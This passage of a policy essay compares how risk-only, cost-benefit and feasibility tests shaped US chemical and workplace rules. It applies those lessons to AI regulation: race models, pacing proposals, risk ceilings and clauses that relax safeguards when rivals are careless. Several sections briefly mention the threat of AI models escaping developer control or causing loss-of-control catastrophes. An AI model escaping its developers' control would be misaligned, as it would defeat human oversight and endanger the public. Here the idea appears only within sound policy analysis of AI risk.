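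To counter the ratchet, a regulator can reward companies for revealing what they know. If it makes a developer's new safeguard compulsory, it could require rivals to pay a reasonable licence fee, so that the inventor gains from the stricter rule. Given the Unocal case, the regulator should require companies to disclose their patents before it writes the standard, and should set the fee at the same time. Puller also mentions a proposal by Robert Innes and Joseph Bial to combine pollution taxes with different standards for different companies. An AI regulator could give a developer that discloses a better method extra time to meet another requirement, but only if the delay would not expose the public to serious danger.

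## How much protection each test has delivered

Gaming weakens rules that already exist, but many hazards never get a rule at all. The protection that a set of rules delivers is roughly the product of four fractions:

protection = stringency × coverage × time × compliance

Stringency is the share of a hazard's harm that a rule would remove if everyone obeyed it. Coverage is the share of total harm that comes from hazards with a rule. Time is the share of the period during which the rules apply, and compliance is the share of the promised reduction that companies deliver.

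Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 chemicals do equal harm and an agency has 30 years to regulate them. It writes very strict rules for ten of them, spread evenly over the period, so each rule applies for half of it on average. If each rule cuts its chemical's harm by 95% and compliance is 80%, the agency prevents 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 of the total harm, or 3.8%. If it instead wrote 60 milder rules, also spread evenly, that each halved the harm with 90% compliance, it would prevent 13.5%.

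No agency publishes all four figures, and the number of rules is the easiest to find. The most useful evidence comes from two American laws in which Congress replaced one test with another while the agency and the kind of hazard stayed the same.

### Toxic air pollutants before and after 1990

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants, which can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to limit them with "an ample margin of safety to protect public health", a risk-only test. Many carcinogens have no known completely safe dose, so a literal reading would have required zero emissions and closed many plants. Officials therefore had good reason not to list a pollutant, since listing one gave the EPA 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to finish it.

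By 1990 the EPA had listed eight hazardous air pollutants and finished standards for seven: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides and arsenic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). Meanwhile, industry reported that more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic pollutants went into the air each year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

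Besides the wording of the law, another cause was that many people believed these pollutants mainly endangered factory workers, whom OSHA already protected. Opponents also fought many of the standards in court. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA did not have to aim for zero. It could first decide what risk was acceptable without considering cost, and then consider cost when it added the margin of safety.

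In 1990 Congress changed the test. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to write standards for each industry instead of each pollutant. Large sources must use the "maximum achievable control technology". For existing plants, the minimum standard is the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. New plants must match the cleanest similar plant. The EPA considers cost only when it decides whether to go beyond these minimums. Eight years after setting a standard, it must check the remaining health risk and tighten the standard if that risk is too high.

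The EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 kinds of source, such as refineries and steel mills. Comparing that number with seven pollutants exaggerates the change, because one pollutant can come from many industries. *Hazardous Air Pollutants* gives a fairer figure of 22 standards in 20 years for the earlier period, or about one a year. The later rate is more than six a year, and each standard usually covers several pollutants.

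The EPA expected the first ten years of standards to cut toxic emissions by nearly 1.5 million tons a year once plants fully complied. That is more than the 1.35 million tons (2.7 billion pounds) in the earlier reports, which came only from larger manufacturers. By the EPA's count, toxic emissions from all sources fell by about 74% between 1990 and 2017. Some of that drop came from cars, which section 112 does not cover, so the new test accounts for only part of it.

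Several other things changed at the same time. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) explains that Congress replaced the EPA's wide discretion over which pollutants to regulate with a list of duties. Congress also set deadlines and required large plants to hold operating permits, which made violations easier to find. The first public inventory of factory emissions, published in 1989, had shown people how much toxic pollution their local plants released.

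Even so, the new test probably helped a good deal, because it was easier to apply. An engineer can measure what the cleanest plants emit, but estimating how many cancers a given concentration of arsenic will cause takes years, and the estimate remains open to dispute. In most of the later risk reviews, the EPA found the remaining risk acceptable, with exceptions such as plants that emit ethylene oxide.

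The EPA finished the technology-based standards for large sources in 2004, about four years late, and the D.C. Circuit struck down several because the agency had miscalculated the minimum. In 2026 the EPA rolled back standards on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants.

### Asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA restrict chemicals that companies make, sell or use. Until 2016 it set a demanding cost-benefit test. The EPA had to weigh costs when deciding whether a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and then choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection.

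In 1989 the EPA used this power to ban nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would prevent 148 or 202 deaths, depending on whether it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on exposure. The judges also thought the EPA had neglected the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not stop a car as well.

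The court sent the rule back, so the EPA could have tried again with more analysis, but it did not. Rothschild (2024) notes that after 1991 the agency gave up using the Act to ban chemicals already on the market. In the Act's first 40 years, the EPA restricted only five of the tens of thousands of existing chemicals, and Congress had specifically ordered the restrictions on one of them, PCBs.

Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the cost-benefit requirement for this record. It probably explains much of it, since the court wanted a separate calculation for each alternative, and few agencies have the resources to do that for thousands of chemicals. But politics had also slowed the asbestos rule. The White House budget office held it up in the mid-1980s, and no later president made a new ban a priority.

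Losing the ban probably mattered less for asbestos than for other chemicals. American asbestos use had already fallen from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, largely because manufacturers feared lawsuits. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, Gelman (2026) traces the modern wave of lawsuits to a 1973 ruling for an insulation worker, which also came from the Fifth Circuit.

### What the 2016 amendment changed

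Since June 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" and, if it does, restrict it enough to remove that risk. Cost still affects which restrictions the EPA chooses, and the agency can exempt critical uses that have no safer substitute. The law is now close to a risk-only test for the level of protection.

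Congress also ordered the EPA to start evaluating ten chemicals at once, set deadlines for the work and expanded the fees that pay for it. By the end of 2024 the agency had issued broad rules on five of them: chrysotile (the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported), methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. It had issued the same number in the previous 40 years, under a less strict test.

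Not all of the rules have lasted. In 2024 the EPA restricted methylene chloride, a solvent that is used in some paint strippers and has killed workers who breathed its fumes. The journalist Steven Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and set an air limit of 2 parts per million for the rest, compared with OSHA's 25. The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in September 2026. It held that the EPA had to find an unreasonable risk for each use, not for the chemical as a whole, and that the agency had no good evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment.

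This law requires "substantial evidence", a higher standard than most rules must meet (Bergeson, *The East Fork Decision*, 2026). The EPA also weakened the rule by telling the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). Yet the danger was not a partisan matter, since the EPA had found in 2020, during President Trump's first term, that 47 of the 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, 2026).

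In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* without deciding whether the rule was sound, because no group had properly shown that it harmed its members. Chemical industry groups had sued because they thought the ban too strict, and the steelworkers' union, firefighters and health organisations because they thought it too weak. This was the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, 35 years after the same court rejected the earlier one. By then American industry was using at most a few hundred tonnes of asbestos a year. The asbestos already in old buildings is a much larger hazard and still has no rule under the Act, though the EPA has promised to propose one by June 2027.

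By June 2026, fourteen chemicals that the EPA had found dangerous were waiting for a proposed rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review. The Act allows two years between an evaluation and a final rule, but the agency finished evaluating 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in August 2020 and still had no final rule almost six years later. It also planned to rewrite its rules on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Courts can also push the agency toward more protection. In May 2026 another appeals court told the EPA to reconsider a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency had not justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated.

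### OSHA's pace and coverage

OSHA, which writes rules under a feasibility test, took an average of more than seven years to set a standard between 1981 and 2010, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The quickest standard took 15 months and the slowest took 19 years. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, the average was seven years and nine months, and more than a quarter of the rules took over ten years.

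Experts and officials told the auditors that the delays came from extra procedures, changing priorities and strict judicial review. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took about 50% longer than the EPA, and that in some cases the auditors could not tell why. In Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), a lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce blamed the delays on OSHA not talking to companies until after it had assessed the risk.

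OSHA adopted most of its chemical limits in 1971 from a 1968 list by an association of industrial hygienists. In 2014 it said that about 95% of its limits had not changed since 1971. It has written full health standards for only about 30 substances. Since 2000 it has set new exposure limits for just three toxic substances: chromium, silica and beryllium.

The rules that do take effect can save many lives. At the old limits for cadmium, OSHA expected 58 to 157 extra lung cancer deaths for every 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. At the 1992 limit it expected 3 to 15, a cut of at least 90%, but workers waited 21 years for that limit.

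*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that OSHA also chose not to set limits as strict as the law allowed. The agency stopped at 5 micrograms for cadmium partly because a lower limit would have made many more people wear respirators full time. For butadiene, government scientists recommended 6 parts per billion, and OSHA chose a limit about 170 times higher. If the law lets OSHA leave respirators out when deciding what is feasible, the agency has more freedom than people usually assume and could have used it to protect workers better.

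A limit that depended on respirators would have lost some of its benefit because workers take them off. OSHA also has little capacity to check that workers wear them, since federal and state agencies together have fewer than 2,000 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces.

### Do strict standards lead to fewer rules?

John Mendeloff, a public policy scholar, argued in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) that OSHA regulated too few chemicals because it regulated each one too strictly. Stricter limits cost companies more, so companies fight them harder in court and in the White House, and OSHA has to gather more evidence to win. Officials who expect a long fight over every chemical take on fewer of them. Mendeloff wanted looser limits on many more substances.

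Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation in general in a 1990 article, *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*. One of his examples was Section 112, which seemed to demand almost perfect safety and so led the EPA to regulate very little.

OSHA tried something close to Mendeloff's plan. In June 1988 it proposed new limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, mostly copied from the hygienists' updated list. Seven months later it tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. It expected to prevent nearly 700 deaths a year at a cost of about $790 million, or a little over $1 million per death prevented. Industry groups and unions sued, the unions partly because they thought some limits were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 376 limits because OSHA had not shown a significant risk and a feasible limit for each chemical, as the Benzene ruling and the Act required.

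OSHA's attempt showed that an agency can write moderate limits quickly, but their moderation did not protect them in court. OSHA had to prove as much about a moderate limit as about a strict one. The table compares the record under each test.

| Law | Period | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | 1970–1990 | Risk-only | Standards for 7 pollutants |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | 1990–2026 | Best existing practice, then a check on remaining risk | Standards for more than 230 kinds of source |
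| Toxic Substances Control Act, existing chemicals | 1976–2016 | Cost-benefit | 5 chemicals restricted |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, existing chemicals | 2016–2026 | Close to risk-only, with cost affecting the method | Broad rules on 5 chemicals, one since struck down |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 1971–2026 | Feasibility | Full standards for about 30 substances |

The strict risk-only test and the much more lenient cost-benefit test both produced very few rules, which is hard to explain by strictness alone. Under both, the EPA had to estimate how dangerous each substance was and defend the estimate in court. OSHA has had to do the same since the Benzene ruling. The most productive programme, section 112 after 1990, let the EPA set standards without first estimating each substance's danger. The evidence a test requires therefore seems to affect the number of rules at least as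 much as its strictness does.

The 2016 amendment is also a problem for Mendeloff's theory, because rules came faster under a stricter test. Under both laws, output rose after Congress told the EPA how many hazards to deal with and by when, even though one test had become less absolute and the other stricter. But Mendeloff was right that strict rules attract determined opponents, and all five of the 2024 rules were challenged in court.

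In *Workers at Risk* (1993), a history of OSHA, the law professors Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro put more of the blame on White House interference, hostile courts and poor management. Some cases clearly fit their account. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. Congress cancelled it four months later, after a change of president, and a different test would not have saved it. Budgets matter too. The EPA was already missing its deadlines, and its power to charge the fees that help pay for chemical reviews was due to expire in September 2026.

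Officials may also soften a strict test without saying so. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* describes a study of the EPA's past decisions. Other things being equal, the agency was less likely to choose a standard that cost more, and more likely to choose one that saved more lives. If agencies weigh costs regardless of their legal test, the tests differ less in practice than their wording suggests.

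### When one missed hazard could matter most

Mendeloff's advice works best when hazards are roughly equal, as in the invented example. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 chemicals cause 80% of the harm. Strict rules on those ten would prevent about 30% of all the harm, while mild rules on 60 chemicals, including those ten, would prevent about 20%. But if the agency applied its ten strict rules to other chemicals, it would prevent less than 1%.

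AI risks are probably uneven in this way, because one catastrophe could outweigh a great many cases of fraud or bad advice. That is a reason to regulate the few worst dangers strictly and to spend heavily on identifying them. For ordinary harms, such as biased recruitment software, many modest rules would probably do more good.

A legislature can speed up regulation by naming the dangers itself, as Congress did in 1990, but such lists become outdated. In 36 years the EPA has removed four pollutants from the section 112 list and added only one, 1-bromopropane, more than 11 years after the first petition to include it. If an AI law names biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, an unforeseen danger could go uncovered for just as long.

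Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. Benzene is the same substance it was in 1978, so a late rule on it is still useful. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5, and at that pace a rule that took as long as OSHA's average would arrive about 30 versions later. A rule that described a particular safeguard would probably be obsolete by then, although a duty to pass up-to-date tests might not be.

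The Toxic Substances Control Act deals with delay differently for new chemicals. A company must notify the EPA before making one, and since 2016 it has had to wait for the agency's decision. The Act allows 90 days for the review, but in practice it takes longer, and Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 submissions waiting in June 2026. A slow review keeps a new chemical off the market, while an existing chemical stays on sale until the EPA finishes a rule. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act would treat AI models like new chemicals. It would cover every advanced model from the first day, and the burden of delay would fall on developers instead of the public. But it would also delay useful products, including some safer than those already on sale.

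The 1990 method could work for AI for the same reason as the good-practice part of ALARP, but the formula would have to change. For an industry with fewer than 30 sources, the Clean Air Act sets the minimum at the average of the best five. If there were only five frontier developers, the minimum would be the average of the whole industry, and the weakest would pull it down. A regulator could instead use the rule for new plants, which requires them to match the single best performer. It would also have to check the remaining risk well before eight years had passed.

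Congress had also provided for the possibility that the EPA would miss its deadlines. If a standard was more than 18 months late, each large plant had to apply for its own limit, usually from the state, at the level the EPA should have set. An AI law could similarly hold every developer to the best competitor's safeguards until the regulator finishes its rule.

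## Competitors the rule does not bind

A regulator can require every developer within its reach to match the best competitor's safeguards, but some competitors will be beyond its reach, usually because they are in another country. The strongest objection to a high alignment tax is that if the rule slows the developers it binds, one of these rivals may overtake them with a model that has weaker safeguards. The public would then bear the burden of the safety measures and still face the danger.

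The four tests deal badly with competitors the rule does not bind. Under a feasibility test, a foreign rival matters only if it takes enough business to close domestic companies, and under a risk-only test it does not matter at all. A cost-benefit or gross-disproportion test can take the rival into account, because a safeguard removes less risk if someone else's model can cause the same catastrophe. But the analyst then has to forecast what the rival will do.

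### A race in which safety uses up computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, and the winner takes a prize. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a cost. Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

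p = B × (Xₚ)^β

s = A × (Xₛ)^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power used for performance and safety, and A, B, α and β describe how productive that computing power is. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. The safety tax is θ. If it is high, a more capable model needs much more safety work to stay equally safe. It can be zero or negative where customers will only buy safe products, as with self-driving cars.

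In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of the individual chances. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are each 90% safe, so the world is 81% safe. A rule that raises one of them to 99% brings the total to 89%, and no rule on that developer alone can bring it above 90%. If the other developer sees a chance to win and cuts its own safety to 80%, the total falls to 79%, lower than the 81% with no rule.

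The other version assumes that only the winner's model can cause a disaster. Suppose the developer under the rule has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, its rival has an 80% chance, and they are equally likely to win. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is then 85%. If the rule raises the first developer's figure to 99% but cuts its chance of winning to 20%, the overall chance falls to about 84%.

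Jensen and colleagues modeled the price of computing power, which a government can influence through taxes or subsidies, rather than a safety rule. When the developers are alike, a higher price for all of them makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. If a developer quadruples all its spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. A higher price for computing power would then help. If θ were 0.5, the same increase in spending would improve the odds by about 40%, and a higher price would do harm.

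A government might try to offset the burden of a rule by subsidising the developers it binds. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm if it goes to a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival, because the rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving many numerical cases, not by proof, and the result for large subsidies assumes that developers care about winning and not about how capable their models are.

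### Why fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a company can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, and its competitors respond by cutting theirs. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large danger does not stop this, because the catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it caused it.

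Suppose, with invented figures, that the first company to release a very powerful model has a 90% chance of winning $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company $1,000 billion. If company A goes first, it expects to lose $10 billion (a $90 billion expected gain minus a $100 billion expected loss). If company B goes first, A has the same chance of catastrophe and no chance of the prize, so it expects to lose $100 billion. A is therefore $90 billion better off going first, although it expects to lose money. If the catastrophe costs ten times as much, A expects to lose $910 billion by going first and $1,000 billion by going second, so going first is still $90 billion better.

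A rule that stops only company A raises its expected loss from $10 billion to $100 billion without making the world any safer. If the rule stops both companies, neither gains or loses anything, which is better than either could do by racing.

The argument assumes that B will go ahead whatever A does. If A were sure that B would wait, A would wait too, because going ahead would lose it $10 billion and waiting would lose it nothing. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation in a model where companies choose before the race begins, provided the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also rules out perpetual racing when the risk is high, although hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. So a large danger can slow a race, but only if each company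 can trust or check what the other is doing.

Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. Liability would impose a cost on the company that releases the model but not on its rival. Under prize sharing, if the winner in the example had to give the loser half, going first would bring no advantage. Neither remedy works easily across borders, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan accepts this limit but expects the threat of liability to deter companies beforehand.

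*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a rule that puts one developer behind may make that developer less careful about everything the rule does not cover.

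### Rules that bind only the customer

A developer outside the rule can also supply organizations bound by it. A government can regulate a local hospital that uses a foreign AI model much more easily than it can regulate the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. As in Tsoy's model, the two share the revenue and each pays for its own safety work.

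A weak rule can backfire in a simplified version of their model. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety of final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
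| Developer must reach 1, specialist must reach 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no rule, the final product has a safety level of 1.0. A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever the developer does, so it stops doing safety work and keeps the savings, leaving the specialist to do all of it.

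The stricter rule on both companies doubles the safety level and raises both profits. Without it, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the revenue split and choose how capable to make the product. They found that weak rules on the specialist alone backfire in a wide range of settings.

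Safety brings in revenue in this example, so the example fits faulty products better than catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders. Still, it is a reason to regulate AI suppliers as well as the businesses that use their products, even when the suppliers are abroad. The EU AI Act covers both, although its duties on high-risk uses have not yet taken effect.

### Gan's model of a risk ceiling with a deadline

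If a rival is a year behind, the leading country can delay development by about a year before losing its lead. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

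Gan's developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against later models too. The risk of losing control of AI in a given month is roughly:

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the risk. Slowing development lengthens the time spent running dangerous models, and it does not reduce the danger of advancing because the developer still takes the same steps. Delay therefore helps only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime.

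The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes three frontier companies and sets the ceiling at about 4.9% a month combined, or 1.6% each.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling, so the developer would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value, and the developer uses all its computing power for it, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of allowed delay. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, the developer cannot keep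 both promises under any plan.

Gan then looks for a plan that keeps both promises. The developer first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path one year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the research that would have taken 50% of its computing power takes only 12.5%, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any plan keeps both.

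| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works (fitted value = 100%) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of service value over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% at the fitted value | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the fitted value | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide the spare computing power with customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

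The 13% figure understates how severe the longer plan is. Customers would receive no service for 30 months, and the percentage is small only because full service afterwards is worth so much more. A developer with no customers for that long would probably close, so a feasibility test like OSHA's would reject the plan. The plan with the smaller loss cuts customers off for 7.5 months and then gives them about 39% of the computing power. But before promising that this plan will work, a regulator must rule out that safety research is less productive than the fitted value, so better evidence about this would directly reduce the loss from the rule.

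These inputs are judgements, mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the fitted value so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to the 40% that the group expected from a cap on risk. The results also assume that what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless along the way, the longer plan requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

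Other people, including the AI researchers whose survey answers Jones cites, put the risk much lower. Because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, the productivity thresholds stay the same, but the benefit shrinks. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the longer plan would cut it to about 0.3%, and customers would still lose 13% of the service value. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not convert either into money. The model therefore shows whether the two promises are feasible together, not whether they are worth the cost. A cost-benefit test would also need a value for the catastrophe, the kind of input Jones's spending estimates depend on.

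A monthly ceiling also does little to limit total risk. If the industry stayed at 4.9% a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The plans in the table do much better only because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Proposals to slow the leaders

The ceiling comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which suggests capping the existential risk each company creates at, for example, 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group admits this is "enormously high" compared with the limit American regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress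 comes from copying American models and methods. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

Members of the same group now doubt that such a cap would work soon. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under pressure would approve models they should not. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI progress by about a year, which they expect to be too little on its own. An auditor can check a share of computing power more easily than a probability, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out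 to be.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Among other measures, he proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

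The delay would be modest, because developers could continue their research with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which is 37 days for a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That would use up most of a four-month lead over China, or about half of an eight-month one, unless China's progress also slowed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of delay, and therefore an agreement with China.

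A delay without useful safety research could do harm. In Gan's scenario, one rule lets developers use only models from 21 months earlier for their research. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running their most dangerous models. Amodei's wait is much shorter, so any effect of this kind should be smaller.

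OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on staged limits, with no fixed deadline, to how far AI may exceed human ability. They would have to stop at each limit until they could show adequate safeguards, so the agreement would be hard to keep if a serious rival had not joined.

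### Clauses that let a developer match a careless rival

Some developers' safety policies account for competitors with weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause before the company rewrote it in 2026. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

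That reasoning holds for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can get help with a weapon from a competitor's unprotected model, blocking the same request on OpenAI's model prevents little harm. The reasoning does not hold for a model that escapes its developer's control, because each additional model is another chance of an escape. This is the difference between Jensen and colleagues' two versions. A clause that relaxed every safeguard would remove protections that still worked.

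The clauses can also trigger one another. If one careless company leads a second to relax its safeguards, a third can cite both as grounds for relaxing its own. A law could allow for competition more safely by letting only the regulator relax a requirement, only for the safeguard that the rival's model has made pointless, and only for a fixed period. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the government could similarly loosen the cap if China accelerated.

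### How large the disadvantage is

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries give up safety rules for leads that do not last. According to data Abiri cites, now more than a year old, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a few months of extra speed brings little lasting advantage. But a short lead also weakens the case for a long pause by one country, because it leaves less time before rivals catch up.

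Abiri also argues that good rules often speed up innovation. This is close to the Porter hypothesis, and the evidence for it is just as mixed. A better reason to doubt the size of the disadvantage is that a rival who copies the leader slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing ahead could therefore give China the same capabilities soon afterwards, and a country that slowed down to improve its security might end up with a longer lead.

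Some safety work need not slow development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which all the extra computing power for safety is diverted from serving customers, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Giving up 11.5% of customer services over the scenario's 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also cutting capability research, within the same limits on delay and lost services, would lower it by less than one more percentage point. The model takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas a real developer that served fewer customers would have less money to buy chips. The result is still a good reason to ask whether the alignment tax falls on customer services or capability research before assuming that the leader will lose its lead.

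Rules on sales can bind foreign companies too. Honda and Volvo had to meet the American car limits to sell in the United States. The EU AI Act also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Such rules cannot cover models that a rival company or government uses only at home, and the fear of losing a military race is greatest for those models.

Only an agreement between governments would cover those models. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could allow years of delay, and possibly decades, instead of about one year. Each country would have to verify how the other used its computing power. Both would also have to plan for the agreement's collapse, since the chips they had held back could then make development faster than if they had never agreed.
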